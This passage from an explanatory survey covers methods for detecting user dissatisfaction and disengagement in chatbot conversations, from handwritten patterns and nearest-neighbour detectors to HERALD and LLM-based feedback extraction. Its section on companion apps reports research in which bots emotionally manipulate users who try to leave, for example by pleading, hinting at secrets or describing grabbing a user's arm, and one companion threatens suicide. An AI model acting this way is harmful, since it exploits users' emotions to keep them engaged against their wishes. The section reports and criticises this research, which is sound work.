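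When a user asked for a new topic, one component of the chatbot handed the conversation over to another. In an invented conversation from Paranjape and colleagues, the user tires of talking about Keanu Reeves, so the film component says "OK, no problem" and a different one asks about favourite animals. See and Manning describe the same kind of hand-over when a user raised something that another component handled better, as in "what do you know about baseball". A record of hand-overs alone would therefore not show whether users wanted to leave a topic or were interested in a new one.

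XiaoIce tried to change the subject before the user asked. At every turn, its topic manager decided whether to switch, using three kinds of evidence:

- the chatbot had found no valid reply and had fallen back on a prepared one
- its reply only repeated the user's words or added nothing new
- the user's messages were becoming bland, such as "OK", "I see" or "go on"

Only the last of these depends on the user's reaction, since the software can detect the other two failures in its own replies. Once it had decided to switch, the manager ranked possible new topics by their relevance to the conversation, freshness, popularity, fit with the user's interests and past acceptance by other users. Zhou and colleagues trained both steps on 50,000 hand-labelled sessions. In a month-long comparison, the topic manager added 0.5 turns to the average session of XiaoIce's general chat. This gain is small,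 and session length is an ambiguous measure for the reasons described above.

The paper's example of a well-timed switch is also unclear. XiaoIce has been talking about Ashin, a singer the user doesn't much care for. According to Zhou and colleagues, XiaoIce detects from the remarks "Ah! Boring" and "Okay, I am going to bed" that the user is about to leave, and so moves on to one of Ashin's songs. But when XiaoIce responds to the first remark by asking what is wrong, the user answers, "Nothing, just being cute". The second remark comes directly after XiaoIce has recommended a good night's sleep, so the user was taking its advice. The conversation does continue happily after the switch, and the user saves the song as a favourite, but neither remark is good evidence that the earlier topic had failed.

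### Can a change of topic raise the alarm?

*TRACE*, the system for finding faults in AI agents, is more cautious about topic switches. A language model gives each sign of dissatisfaction a confidence between 0 and 1, so the weight of a sign limits how high it can score:

| Sign | Weight | Highest possible score |
|---|---|---|
| Correction by the user, thumbs-down or failed tool | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Rephrasing, repetition or request for clarification | 0.8 | 0.8 |
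| Negative sentiment or abrupt change of topic | 0.5 | 0.5 |

A change of topic doesn't reach the 0.7 threshold that triggers an investigation, even when the model's confidence is 100%. Rephrasing reaches it only if the model's confidence is at least 0.875.

The software counts only the highest score, so irritation followed by an abrupt change of subject gets no more than 0.5. If it treated the two signs as independent, each with an even chance of being right, the combined score would be 1 − (0.5 × 0.5) = 0.75, enough to trigger an investigation. Taking the maximum avoids many false alarms, but it will miss people who give up without correcting anything.

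The table omits abandoned conversations because *TRACE* handles them inconsistently. Its list of signals classes an abrupt ending as an explicit sign, which has a weight of 1.0 and triggers an investigation by itself. But its scoring instructions give abandonment a weight of 0.5, which is too low to trigger one. For a text chatbot whose users mostly leave silently, a weight of 1.0 could trigger investigations of a large share of ordinary conversations.

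TRACE also has an optional step that treats a change of topic as normal. It divides long conversations into segments wherever the subject shifts or the user says something like "On a different topic...", so that later steps can examine each question separately. The detector may then miss these shifts. All 75 test conversations were synthetic, so the tests don't show how well either approach works on real users.

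### Companion apps that resist goodbyes

Chirpy Cardinal asked users to confirm that they wanted to leave, and it ended the conversation if they said yes. Many companion apps, which offer friendship or romance with an artificial character, try to change the user's mind. De Freitas and colleagues tested six of these apps by having a language model play the user for four exchanges and then sending a stock farewell such as "I think I'll log off now". They did this 200 times per app, and two of the researchers judged whether each reply to the farewell was emotionally manipulative.

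The rates were 59% for PolyBuzz, 57% for Talkie, 31% for Replika, 26.5% for Character.ai and 13.5% for Chai. Flourish, which belongs to a public benefit corporation, had none. The paper's average of 37.4% excludes Flourish. With Flourish included, the share across all 1,200 farewells is 31.2%. The most common tactic was suggesting that the user was leaving too soon. Others included claiming to need the user, hinting that there was more to tell, and ignoring the farewell.

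To test whether such answers work, the researchers had 1,161 US adults chat with a bot for 15 minutes and then send a goodbye chosen from a short list. The bot replied with either a polite farewell or one of five manipulative answers. Participants could then leave or keep talking for up to ten minutes.

| Bot's answer to the goodbye | Average messages sent afterwards | Average seconds spent afterwards |
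|---|---|---|
| Polite farewell | 0.23 | 16 |
| Claims to need the user | 0.93 | 42 |
| Says the user is leaving too soon | 0.98 | 43 |
| Demands an answer | 1.46 | 55 |
| Describes grabbing the user's arm | 1.59 | 63 |
| Wants to "say one more thing" | 3.60 | 98 |

In De Freitas and colleagues' statistical analysis, anger and curiosity helped explain why people wrote more after a manipulative answer, but enjoyment did not. The researchers also read 250 of the conversations that continued after such an answer, and in 75.4% of them the user said again that they were leaving. Many were being polite, including one participant who answered a run of pleas by assuring the bot that it had been "more than enough".

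These participants were paid, had first used the bot 15 minutes earlier and said goodbye because the study told them to, so the effect may be larger or smaller for someone leaving a companion they have used for several months. *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (Hiniker, 2026) used diaries and interviews to follow 16 young adults in romantic relationships with AI companions. The companions coaxed them to keep talking and claimed to need their care. One companion threatened suicide when the user suggested ending the relationship.

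Resistance of this kind makes goodbyes much less useful as feedback. A conversation of 20 user turns that ends with one goodbye has a stop rate of 5%. If the bot pleads and the user writes two more messages, the second of them another goodbye, the stop rate rises to two in 22 turns, or 9.1%. Although nothing before the first goodbye has changed, the conversation is now a tenth better if judged by length and nearly twice as bad if judged by stop rate.

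The position of the stop also becomes misleading. A developer who looks at what came before the final goodbye will find the bot's plea to stay, and may miss an earlier reply that made the user want to leave. Looking at what came before the first goodbye avoids this, unless the bot hints at a secret and the user answers, "Sure what is it?" That user then seems never to have meant to leave. If the developer also trains the bot on whether users reply, the hint counts as a success.

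Complaints won't reliably reveal the problem, because the tactic that kept people talking longest also drew complaints least often. Among conversations that continued after the bot's message, 4.1% contained a negative reaction to "one more thing", compared with 32.6% when the bot described grabbing the user's arm. In a separate experiment, the "one more thing" message made readers no more inclined to quit the app than a neutral farewell did, but the needy and coercive messages did make them more inclined to quit. Users who act on that feeling may close the app next time without saying goodbye, so a count of goodbyes would miss them.

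## How do rules and labelled examples turn an utterance into a score?

See and Manning's 2021 detector for Chirpy Cardinal uses handwritten patterns to catch the most common complaints and compares all other utterances with labelled examples. Researchers now often use large language models instead, but the detector is still useful to study because every step is simple enough to follow by hand.

### Patterns

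A pattern is a template with gaps that software compares with the user's words. Hancock, Bordes and colleagues (2019), in *Learning from Dialogue after Deployment*, list six patterns they wrote for a typed chatbot. One matches any message with "i" followed later by "said", "asked" or "told". It catches "that's not what i said", but it would also flag "i told my sister about it". None of the six matches "you already said that!" or "wrong answer", both of which their users wrote. Three require a question mark, so they could not match the unpunctuated text from Chirpy Cardinal's speech recogniser.

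Chirpy Cardinal's developers wrote patterns to catch the most common wordings of each of their eight types of dissatisfaction. A match was usually right, but the patterns missed less common wordings. In a random sample of 100 exchanges with the neural model, See and Manning found 12 in which the user had expressed dissatisfaction earlier in the same discussion. The patterns must have missed those complaints, because a match should have made another component take over.

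Some misses are acceptable in a live bot because a false match might end a conversation the user was enjoying. Misses matter more when someone counts complaints afterwards, so See and Manning built a detector with higher recall.

### Nearest neighbours

One expert on the team labelled 3,240 user utterances, marking which types each one expressed. At the rates the finished detector later estimated, a random sample of that size would have contained about eight complaints of being misheard and one of repetition. To find more examples, See and Manning took utterances from conversations with one-star ratings, and others that an existing classifier had scored highly as complaints, goodbyes or requests for clarification. They also included the most common utterances.

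To compare a new utterance with the labelled utterances, the detector first turns it into numbers using DialoGPT-large, a language model for conversation that the team had trained further on Chirpy Cardinal's own conversations. The model produces 1,280 numbers for each word or part of a word, and the detector averages each one across the utterance to get an embedding. Utterances with similar meanings tend to have embeddings that point in similar directions, so the detector can find the labelled utterances closest to the new one, called its nearest neighbours.

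The detector then gives the utterance a score between 0 and 1 for each type, using the first of these rules that applies:

1. If the expert has labelled this exact utterance, the score is that label: 1 if it belongs to the type and 0 if it doesn't.
2. If the utterance matches the pattern for the type, the score is 1.
3. Otherwise, the score is the share of its *k* nearest neighbours that the expert labelled with the type.

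The human label comes first, so it can correct a pattern that misclassifies a common utterance. The number of neighbours, *k*, differs by type.

Suppose a user says "dinner is ready i better head off", which has no label and matches no pattern. Its seven nearest neighbours might be these, closest first:

1. "i better get going" (Stop)
2. "i have to go eat dinner" (Stop)
3. "i'm making dinner" (no dissatisfaction)
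4. "i gotta go now" (Stop)
5. "we had dinner already" (no dissatisfaction)
6. "i'm about to eat" (no dissatisfaction)
7. "dinner was good" (no dissatisfaction)

For Stop, *k* is 4. Three of the four closest neighbours are stop requests, so the score is 0.75. See and Manning assigned an utterance to a type if it scored at least 0.5, so this one counts as a stop request.

### Why the rates don't add up

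See and Manning also scored each utterance for "any" dissatisfaction, using seven neighbours. The utterance about dinner scores 3/7, or 0.43, because the three extra neighbours show no dissatisfaction. It therefore counts as a stop request but not as "any" dissatisfaction, even though that category includes stop requests.

The opposite can happen too. Suppose another utterance has two privacy objections, one complaint of repetition and one request for clarification among its seven nearest neighbours, and no others further away. It scores 4/7, or 0.57, for "any", but no single type comes close to 0.5.

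Cases like this explain why the rate for "any" (11.56%) is higher than the sum of the eight types (9.03%). The detector counted at least 2.53% of the responses, or about 10,000 utterances, as dissatisfied without assigning them to any type. That is more than a fifth of all the dissatisfaction it found. Some of these may be real complaints that are hard to classify, and others are probably false alarms, but the published figures don't show how many there are of each.

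### How well the detector did

See and Manning tested the detector by removing each labelled utterance in turn and scoring it using the rest. They tried every value of *k* from 1 to 30 and kept the best for each type.

| Type | Best *k* | AUPRC |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | 4 | 0.828 |
| Any | 7 | 0.787 |
| Offensive | 5 | 0.705 |
| Criticism | 28 | 0.647 |
| Clarification | 10 | 0.616 |
| Privacy | 8 | 0.504 |
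| Negative navigation | 4 | 0.492 |
| Repetition | 4 | 0.476 |
| Misheard | 26 | 0.474 |

These scores are slightly flattering, because See and Manning chose *k* using the same utterances that they report results for.

Stop requests are probably the easiest to detect because people use a small number of stock phrases. Most Alexa Prize conversations also ended with one, so the labelled set probably contained plenty of examples. Complaints of being misheard vary more because users often repeat whatever the bot got wrong. "I said monday" is a complaint if the bot just talked about Sunday, but an ordinary answer if it asked which day the user mentioned. The detector can't distinguish the two because its input doesn't include what the bot said.

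The table may exaggerate the difference, however. Random guessing has an AUPRC equal to the base rate, and See and Manning don't report how many of the 3,240 utterances belonged to each type. See's doctoral thesis, *Neural Generation of Open-Ended Text and Dialogue* (2021), describes the same detector but doesn't give the numbers either. If 30% of the labelled utterances were stop requests and 2% were complaints of being misheard, the detector would have beaten guessing by a factor of less than 3 on stop requests and more than 20 on complaints of being misheard.

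### From the labelled set to real conversations

Searching for dissatisfied utterances makes labelling efficient, but it makes the detector's precision look higher than it will be in use. Suppose 10% of the utterances in a labelled set are complaints of being misheard, and a detector catches 80% of these and wrongly flags 2% of everything else. The table shows how the same detector performs when only 0.24% of utterances are such complaints, the rate See and Manning estimated for Chirpy Cardinal.

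| | Labelled set | Real conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Utterances | 1,000 | 100,000 |
| Complaints of being misheard | 100 | 240 |
| Complaints caught | 80 | 192 |
| False alarms | 18 | 1,995 |
| Precision | 82% | 9% |

The detector is no worse at distinguishing complaints from other utterances, but there are now about 416 other utterances for each complaint instead of nine. To keep its precision at 82%, it could wrongly flag only about one in 2,300 non-complaints.

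The drop would probably be smaller in practice. Many of the harmless utterances in an enriched set resemble complaints, because they come from the same bad conversations. Real conversations contain far more answers like "yes" and "pizza", which are easy to recognise as harmless. Chirpy Cardinal's detector also uses the expert's own labels for the most common utterances, so it gets those wrong only if the expert did.

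See and Manning's results also rule out a false-alarm rate as high as 2% for the Misheard type. With a threshold of 0.5, the detector flagged only 0.24% of all responses as Misheard, counting both correct and mistaken flags. But even a false-alarm rate of 0.12% would mean that half of the flagged utterances were mistakes, which would make the true rate of such complaints uncertain.

To collect 100 confirmed examples of each type for another part of the study, the researchers checked utterances by hand and rejected the wrong ones. They don't report how many they rejected. That number would have given a direct measure of precision, but at a much looser threshold than 0.5, because the utterances only had to score above 0.

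### Complaints as one dialogue act among many

Another approach is to classify everything users do in a conversation into categories that linguists call dialogue acts, such as complaining, asking a question, agreeing and saying thank you. *MIDAS, A Dialog Act Annotation Scheme for Open-Domain Human-Machine Spoken Conversations* (Yu and Yu, 2019) defines 23 of them for people talking to chatbots. A new scheme was needed because the existing ones were designed for conversations between people. A classifier trained on labelled telephone calls was right only 47% of the time on speech to a chatbot.

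Two annotators labelled 468 conversations with Gunrock, which contained about 12,900 segments of user speech. They first labelled 1,185 segments in common and reached a kappa of 0.94, which is very high. Two of the acts correspond closely to signs of dissatisfaction:

- **Complaint** means a complaint about what the other party said, such as "you didn't answer my question". The annotators used it for 244 segments, or 1.9%.
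- **Closing** means ending the conversation, as in "nice talking to you" or "goodbye". They used it for 540 segments, or 4.2%.

"What are you talking about" also counts as a complaint, so the label covers much of what See and Manning call Clarification. Requests to change the subject are spread across other labels. If the bot asks about books and the user says "i don't want to talk about books", MIDAS labels this as both a negative answer and a command, so a developer looking only at complaints would miss it.

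Yu and Yu report their classifier's results as F1, which is twice the product of precision and recall divided by their sum, so it is high only when both are high. Their best model reached an F1 of 79%, averaged over all the acts. This average is a poor measure of how well the model detects complaints, because missing every complaint would lower it by only about two points.

They also measured how much context helps. A version of the model given only the user's current words scored 71%, compared with 79% for one also given what came just before. For example, "I don't think so" simply answers "have you read the book", but after "do you want to talk about books" it is also a request for another topic. The more recent *Beyond Fluent Responses* suggests looking further back, because a change in how the user behaves or writes may be a sign of dissatisfaction.

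Context doesn't always help, though. When Paranjape and colleagues used a MIDAS classifier to recognise questions in Chirpy Cardinal, the classifier seemed to rely too heavily on the bot's preceding words. They replaced it with a model that used only the user's words and reached an F1 of 0.92.

### Moving a classifier to another bot

Paranjape and colleagues trained their own classifier on the MIDAS data. It scored 0.78 on conversations with Gunrock but only 0.53 on 602 examples from Chirpy Cardinal. Both were Alexa Prize entrants that spoke to the same kind of user, but the researchers suspect that the bots talked differently and so got different replies.

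They tried to close the gap without more human labelling by using the classifier to label Chirpy Cardinal's conversations, then training it on the examples it labelled with the most confidence. Adding about 62,000 of these examples raised the score only to 0.54, perhaps because they mostly repeated patterns the classifier had already learned. Adding 2,407 examples labelled by hand raised it to 0.81.

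To save time, the annotators started from the classifier's guesses and chose a label themselves only when a guess was wrong. They prioritized the categories they most wanted to improve, including complaints. They also added labels such as correction and clarification, which MIDAS had not separated from other acts.

Chirpy Cardinal used the classifier's complaint label to detect general complaints, and patterns to identify specific kinds, such as complaints about being misheard, so that it could give a fitting answer. It also used the classifier's closing label to help decide when to ask whether a user wanted to leave. Complaints were associated with lower conversation ratings, and expressions of appreciation with higher ones. This suggests the labels captured something users cared about, although Paranjape and colleagues don't report how accurate the classifier was on complaints alone.

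### Learning from users' own scores

All of these labels depend on an annotator's reading of the user's words. Hancock and colleagues instead had the users, who were paid crowd workers, rate each of the chatbot's replies from 1 to 5 when they wrote their next message. They counted a 1 as dissatisfied and a 3, 4 or 5 as satisfied, and discarded the 2s to separate the two groups more clearly.

They then trained a classifier to recognise dissatisfaction from the chatbot's reply and the worker's next message, and compared it with their six patterns and with a method that flagged the chatbot's low-confidence replies.

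| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six patterns | 0.91 | 0.27 | 0.42 |
| Chatbot's uncertainty | 0.39 | 0.99 | 0.56 |
| Classifier, 1,000 examples | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| Classifier, 5,000 examples | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.88 |
| Classifier, 40,000 examples | 0.96 | 0.84 | 0.90 |

The patterns were nearly always right when they flagged a message, but they missed almost three quarters of the dissatisfied messages. Training on a thousand labelled examples worked much better. Training on forty times as many raised precision further but left recall at 0.84. Perhaps the messages still missed contained no visible sign of displeasure, in which case more data of the same kind wouldn't help.

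The researchers also tried to detect very good replies, rated 5, and largely failed. Even with more than 34,000 examples, precision never rose above 0.70 at a recall of 10% or more. They explain that messages after very good replies look like normal conversation, whereas dissatisfied messages resemble one another because most express confusion or ask for clarification. This similarity makes a nearest-neighbour detector workable for dissatisfaction.

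Patterns can still catch complaints that a classifier misses. In one of the published conversations, the user objects, "that has nothing to do with what i said", and the chatbot keeps talking about straightening its hair. The classifier missed this complaint, but the pattern for "i" followed by "said" would have caught it. In another conversation, the classifier caught "wrong answer", which none of the patterns match. See and Manning's detector gets some of the benefit of both methods by checking patterns before neighbours.

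Several features of the study make the task easier than it would be for a deployed chatbot. Discarding the 2s removed many borderline cases. The workers also rated every reply, which may have encouraged them to voice complaints. The chatbot often said absurd things, such as offering "tights with peanut butter peas", so complaints were common.

At most about 38% of the test messages expressed dissatisfaction, because one version of the uncertainty method caught every such message with a precision of 38%. If the share was close to that limit, the classifier trained on 1,000 examples wrongly flagged about 10% of satisfied messages. At Chirpy Cardinal's estimated rate of 11.56% for any dissatisfaction, the same error rates would reduce the classifier's precision from 84% to about 53%.

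Hancock and colleagues used the classifier in a "self-feeding chatbot". When a user seemed dissatisfied, the bot apologised and asked what it should have said instead. When the user seemed satisfied, it saved the user's message as an example of good conversation. The researchers then trained the bot on both kinds of example and tested how often it could pick a person's actual reply from 20 options. Accuracy rose from 30.3% to 39.7% for a bot that had started with 20,000 examples of human conversation, but only from 44.7% to 46.3% for one that had started with 131,000.

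A detector for this purpose doesn't have to be perfect, because a false alarm only leads to an unnecessary question. But too many apologies would annoy a real user, who, unlike a crowd worker, can leave.

### What privacy rules prevented

Only official team members could read Alexa Prize conversations, so See and Manning couldn't hire crowd workers to label them. Their detector therefore depends on one expert's judgement of 3,240 utterances. See and Manning measured agreement on the bot's errors by having a second team member label some of them, but they report no such check for the dissatisfaction labels. Don-Yehiya and colleagues' annotators sometimes disagreed about such labels, so a second annotator might have labelled a fair number of See and Manning's utterances differently.

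The same rules prevented See and Manning from releasing the 393,841 exchanges behind their estimates, so outsiders can't check the rates or count the false alarms. Hancock and colleagues, whose users were paid workers, published their 42,000 satisfaction ratings. Yu and Yu also shared their labelled data, even though it came from Alexa Prize users.

Chirpy Cardinal's public software repository, *Codebase for chirpy cardinal*, includes the patterns and the trained dialogue-act classifier. According to its guide, later changes to a software library have broken some of the code for rebuilding the models. The guide doesn't mention the nearest-neighbour detector, which would be harder to share than most classifiers. The detector has to look up its labelled utterances, or at least their embeddings and labels, every time it scores a new utterance, whereas a neural classifier can run without its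 training examples.

Developers of another chatbot could build the same kind of detector from their own users' utterances, and they would probably need to, given how poorly the MIDAS classifier transferred from Gunrock to Chirpy Cardinal.

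## Can a detector be trained without labelling thousands of turns?

See and Manning's detector needed 3,240 hand-labelled utterances. HERALD, the 2021 disengagement detector from Liang and colleagues, reduces this work by using handwritten rules to label the training data, then a smaller set of human labels to find the rules' mistakes.

The researchers tested HERALD on spoken conversations between the Gunrock chatbot and people recruited for a lab study (Gunrock Movie), and on typed conversations with chatbots from the 2018 contest (ConvAI2).

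| | Gunrock Movie | ConvAI2 |
|---|---|---|
| Unlabelled turns for training | 5,644 | 18,306 |
| Turns labelled by two experts | 2,831 | 1,893 |
| Share of labelled turns judged disengaged | 18% | 11% |
| Agreement between the experts (kappa) | 0.78 | 0.76 |

Part of the experts' labelled data became the test set, and another part, the development set, helped to clean up the rules' labels.

### Labels from rules

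HERALD first splits each response into segments, so that "No. Have you?" becomes two. It then searches each segment for patterns that cover 14 kinds of disengaged remark, such as cursing the bot or hesitating. It also runs Yu and Yu's dialogue-act classifier and treats six of the 23 acts, including complaint, closing and negative answer, as signs of disengagement. A match from either the patterns or the classifier is enough to label the response as disengaged.

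A complaint, an expression of dislike or a request to stop counts as disengagement wherever it appears in the user's response. A flat answer counts only in the last segment, so "No. Have you?" is labelled engaged.

These are called weak labels because they come from rules and contain more mistakes than careful human labels would. Liang and colleagues used them to fine-tune BERT, a language model Google released in 2018. BERT's input includes the preceding conversation as well as the user's response, so it can learn from context that the patterns don't use.

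### Finding the rules' mistakes

BERT also learns from the wrong labels. To find them, HERALD uses the Shapley value, a game-theory method for dividing a team's winnings among its members. If the members join one at a time in random order, a member's Shapley value is the average change in the winnings when that member joins. In HERALD, the members are training examples and the winnings are the classifier's score on the development set. An example with a wrong label tends to lower that score, so its Shapley value tends to be negative.

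Calculating these Shapley values directly would mean training BERT on every possible subset of the examples, and even 30 examples have more than a billion subsets. HERALD therefore uses BERT only to convert each turn into a list of numbers, then classifies the turns with a nearest-neighbour method like See and Manning's. *Efficient Task-Specific Data Valuation for Nearest Neighbor Algorithms* (Jia, Dao and colleagues, 2019) had proved that the Shapley values for such a classifier can be calculated with a short formula once the examples are sorted by distance.

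Take one development turn whose correct label is known, and number the *N* training examples from the closest (1) to the farthest (*N*). Let *c*(*i*) be 1 if example *i* has the correct label for that turn and 0 if it doesn't, and let *K* be the number of neighbours the classifier consults. The values *s*(*i*) are:

*s*(*N*) = *c*(*N*) / *N*

*s*(*i*) = *s*(*i* + 1) + [*c*(*i*) − *c*(*i* + 1)] / *K* × min(*K*, *i*) / *i*

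The calculation starts with the farthest example and works inwards. Suppose there are three examples, *K* is 1, and the labels are right, wrong and right in order of distance:

- The farthest example gets 1/3.
- The middle one gets 1/3 + (0 − 1) × 1/2 = −1/6.
- The closest one gets −1/6 + (1 − 0) × 1 = 5/6.

The classifier scores 1 with all three examples because the closest one has the right label, and the values add up to that score. The mislabelled example lowers the score only if it is added after the farthest example and before the closest. This happens in one of the six possible orders, and the score then drops from 1 to 0, which confirms the −1/6.

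HERALD sets *K* to 10 and averages each example's value over all the development turns. It also enters every training turn twice, once labelled engaged and once labelled disengaged, and deletes the copies with negative values. If only the copy that contradicts the rules' label is left, the cleaning has in effect corrected that label. Liang and colleagues then train BERT again on the remaining copies.

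This procedure sometimes leaves a turn with two conflicting labels. A wrong label can do little harm if the turn is unlike anything in the development set, so the procedure may keep both copies. BERT probably learns little from such a contradictory pair.

### What the cleaning adds

The table gives the balanced accuracy of each version on the test sets.

| Detector | Gunrock Movie | ConvAI2 |
|---|---|---|
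| Patterns alone | 62.8% | 72.0% |
| Dialogue-act classifier alone | 72.7% | 63.6% |
| Full rules (both of the above) | 78.3% | 76.6% |
| BERT trained on the development set | 74.0% | 75.0% |
| BERT trained on weak labels | 80.6% | 78.8% |
| BERT trained on both | 80.7% | 80.5% |
| HERALD (BERT trained on cleaned labels) | 86.2% | 86.2% |

BERT trained on weak labels did better than the rules that produced them, perhaps because it recognised wordings similar to the rules' patterns. Human labels were much more useful for cleaning the weak labels, which added 5.6 points on Gunrock Movie and 7.5 on ConvAI2, than as extra training data, which added 0.2 and 1.7.

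Other methods of finding harmful training examples can replace Shapley values in this approach. Influence functions and TracIn each reached about 83% on Gunrock Movie. *A Note on "Efficient Task-Specific Data Valuation for Nearest Neighbor Algorithms"* (2023) refines the nearest-neighbour formula, and the new version finds mislabelled examples better than the original on most of the datasets tested.

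The "86% user disengagement detection accuracy" in the paper's summary is balanced accuracy, not the share of HERALD's alarms that are right. Suppose HERALD judges 86% of disengaged turns and 86% of engaged turns correctly. In 1,000 ConvAI2 turns, it would catch 95 of the 110 disengaged ones and raise about 125 false alarms, so 57% of its alarms would be wrong. On Gunrock Movie, where disengagement is more common, 42% would be wrong. That may be good enough for choosing which conversations a developer should read, but a bot that changed the subject at every alarm would often interrupt someone who was happy with it.

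### How much work it saves

The development set for Gunrock Movie contained 67 conversations, or roughly 1,400 turns. Liang and colleagues report that labelling it took less than an hour, or about two and a half seconds per turn. That seems very fast for a judgement that depends on context, so another team should probably allow more time.

HERALD's rules also took work to write. The patterns for each kind of remark contain 87.7 "or" clauses on average, more than 1,200 in total. The dialogue-act classifier was trained on about 10,300 hand-labelled segments, all from Gunrock's users. Without it, HERALD's balanced accuracy falls from 78.3% to 62.8% on Gunrock Movie, but only from 76.6% to 72.0% on ConvAI2.

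ConvAI2 is therefore the better guide to what a team with a new chatbot could expect, and HERALD reached 86.2% there as well. But the researchers had looked at disengaged turns from ConvAI2 when they designed the rules, so this still isn't a test on an unfamiliar chatbot.

### Flat answers matter more than complaints

Liang and colleagues also removed each group of rules in turn, and the table shows how many points balanced accuracy fell each time. These tests used only the rules, without BERT or the cleaning.

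| Rules removed | Loss on Gunrock Movie | Loss on ConvAI2 |
|---|---|---|
| Complaints about the bot | 0.1 | 5.4 |
| Dislike of the topic | 0.4 | 1.1 |
| Requests to end the topic or conversation | 6.8 | 4.6 |
| Flat answers | 20.0 | 8.3 |

Removing the complaint rules made almost no difference on the spoken conversations, although these rules matched just under 2% of turns in both collections. Disengaged turns are rarer in ConvAI2, so complaints make up a larger share of them. In the spoken data, other rules may already have caught most of the complaining turns, or the complaint rules' false alarms may have cancelled out their correct matches.

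Flat answers made the largest difference in both collections. The paper also reports F2, an average of precision and recall that favours recall. By a rough estimate from the two scores, the other three groups alone catch about a fifth of disengaged turns in the spoken conversations and two fifths in the typed ones. This estimate assumes that the test sets have the same share of disengaged turns as the labelled data as a whole.

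A measure based on overt complaints would catch even less, because those three groups also include dislike of the topic and requests to stop. See and Manning's scheme also leaves out flat answers, so a bot could bore many users and still have a low dissatisfaction rate. Comparing voice and text chatbots by complaint rate would be risky too, since complaints seem to make up different shares of disengagement in speech and in text.

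But these results depend on the experts being right that flat answers show disengagement, and nobody asked the users. Liang and colleagues suggest that flat answers are more common in speech because people have less time to think. If so, some flat answers reflect hesitation rather than boredom. One of their examples of a disengaged response, "Hmm... That's a hard one, let me think", could easily come from someone taking the question seriously. Complaints are rarer but show much more clearly what the user thinks.

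### Mistakes it corrects and mistakes it misses

The Shapley step corrected some errors that would be hard to fix with more patterns. One was the request to stop talking about movies, from which speech recognition had dropped the "don't". It got a negative value, and the cleaning changed its label from engaged to disengaged, probably because the remaining words still resembled other requests to change the subject. Yu and Yu print a Gunrock conversation with a similar error, in which the recogniser turned "i have not read a book in a while" into its opposite.

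The cleaning also corrected a false positive. The rules had labelled a user as disengaged for using the word "disagree" while defending a film that the bot said it disliked.

To check whether low values indicate bad examples, Liang and colleagues removed training examples one at a time, starting with the lowest values, and tested a nearest-neighbour classifier after each removal. The classifier's performance improved up to a point. Removing examples at random, or starting with the highest values, made its performance worse.

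The cleaning can't recover every kind of disengagement that the rules miss. For example, HERALD failed to flag a user who answered a question about films with "I have a question for you social bot". Liang and colleagues attribute this partly to a gap in the patterns for topic changes.

### What came after

Language models now do much of the work that Liang and colleagues did by hand. In *Interpretable User Satisfaction Estimation for Conversational Systems with Large Language Models*, Lin, Neville and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 write the criteria for judging satisfaction. GPT-4 read conversations labelled as satisfying or dissatisfying, listed up to three reasons for each label, and condensed the reasons into ten signs of satisfaction and ten of dissatisfaction. It then scored new conversations against both lists. With little training data, this worked better than classifiers based on embeddings.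 They also trained a smaller, cheaper model to recognise individual signs, so that GPT-4 wouldn't have to read every conversation. As in HERALD, the small model learns from labels that software produced.

*LLM-guided Plan and Retrieval* (2025) also has a language model write the criteria, although its tests cover only task-oriented dialogue. People may still edit a list that a model writes. *Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector* (2026) used Gemini 2.5 Flash to identify 61 reasons why users disengaged in 16,077 logs, including sessions with coding agents. Two researchers then merged these reasons into eight types. *TRACE* puts its list of signs directly into a language model's prompt.

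Prompting a model in this way needs no training set, and it can work far better than a crude list of keywords. *Stupid robot, I want to speak to a human!* (Hernandez Caralt, Sekulić and colleagues, 2024) tested both on 555 conversations with a system that books appointments and transfers callers. The company's keywords, mostly swear words and insults, raised no false alarms but caught only 1% of frustrated conversations. HERALD's patterns are much broader, so this result doesn't test its approach.

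Small trained models can compete with large prompted ones when users themselves supply the labels. *Beyond Fluent Responses* fine-tuned a compact version of BERT on about 500 messages to ChatGPT and reached an AUPRC of 0.33 from the user's message alone. GPT-5.1, prompted without examples, reached 0.26, and guessing would score 0.18. All of these scores are low, and the test sets had only about 250 messages each.

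The same study tried anomaly detection, which looks for messages that differ from the rest. The best of these methods scored only 0.20 when given the user's message alone, and 0.33 when also given the user's previous message. "SHORTER", for example, is easier to recognise as a complaint after a longer, more detailed request.

Handwritten patterns are also still in use. In March 2026, Anthropic accidentally leaked code from its programming assistant, Claude Code. According to Scientific American's *WTF, Anthropic's Claude Code keeps track of every time you swear*, the code contained patterns that flag profanity, insults and phrases such as "this sucks". Alex Kim, an independent developer who analysed the leak, said that patterns cost almost nothing to run, whereas a language model would be expensive at that scale. Kim called the signal a "product health metric" that shows whether frustration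 rises or falls between releases. The count can show this trend even if it misses most frustrated users, as long as the share it misses stays about the same.

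## How well do language models find feedback in conversations with today's assistants?

A developer can now look for feedback by giving a language model a conversation and a description of the kinds of feedback, then asking it to pick out the user messages that fit. This is easy to set up because it doesn't require writing patterns or training a classifier, but the model makes many mistakes. Researchers have used the method on hundreds of thousands of conversations with general-purpose assistants, and estimates of how common feedback is range from about 30% to over 90%.

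### Putting the categories into a prompt

Don-Yehiya and colleagues used this method on LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of a million conversations from a website where people try out and compare language models. Their prompt lists their five classes of feedback, from rephrasing to praise, with a short example of each. The model, Mixtral-8x7B, returns the class of each piece of feedback and a quote from the user, called a span. A script discards any span that doesn't occur in one of the user's messages, because language models sometimes misquote.

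The researchers compared Mixtral's results with the 101 pieces of feedback they had found by hand in 77 of 223 conversations. Mixtral flagged 134 spans, and 58 of them were right. Over 1,000 random resamplings of the data, precision averaged 0.43 and recall 0.58. Mixtral chose the right class for only 38 of the 58, which lowers precision to 0.28 and recall to 0.38. It never confused praise with criticism, but it also never used the class for complaints without a correction, such as "That's incorrect", although the annotator had found 13 of them.

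The scoring rule may make Mixtral look worse than it is. To count as correct, Mixtral's span had to lie entirely within the annotator's span and be at least half as long. If the annotator marked "that's wrong" and Mixtral returned "no, that's wrong", the rule would count both a false alarm and a miss, although a developer would find the result useful. Other false alarms were debatable, such as the question about running the model on the user's own computer. The two human annotators also disagreed about some messages, so no detector could fully agree with both.

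In the full collection, 334,319 conversations had more than one exchange. Mixtral found 173,859 pieces of feedback in 115,312 of them. If its precision was the same as in the test, about 75,000 of these are correct by the annotator's standard. The share of conversations with feedback, 34.5%, matches the share the annotator found by hand, partly because false alarms happened to make up for missed feedback.

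### Labelling every message

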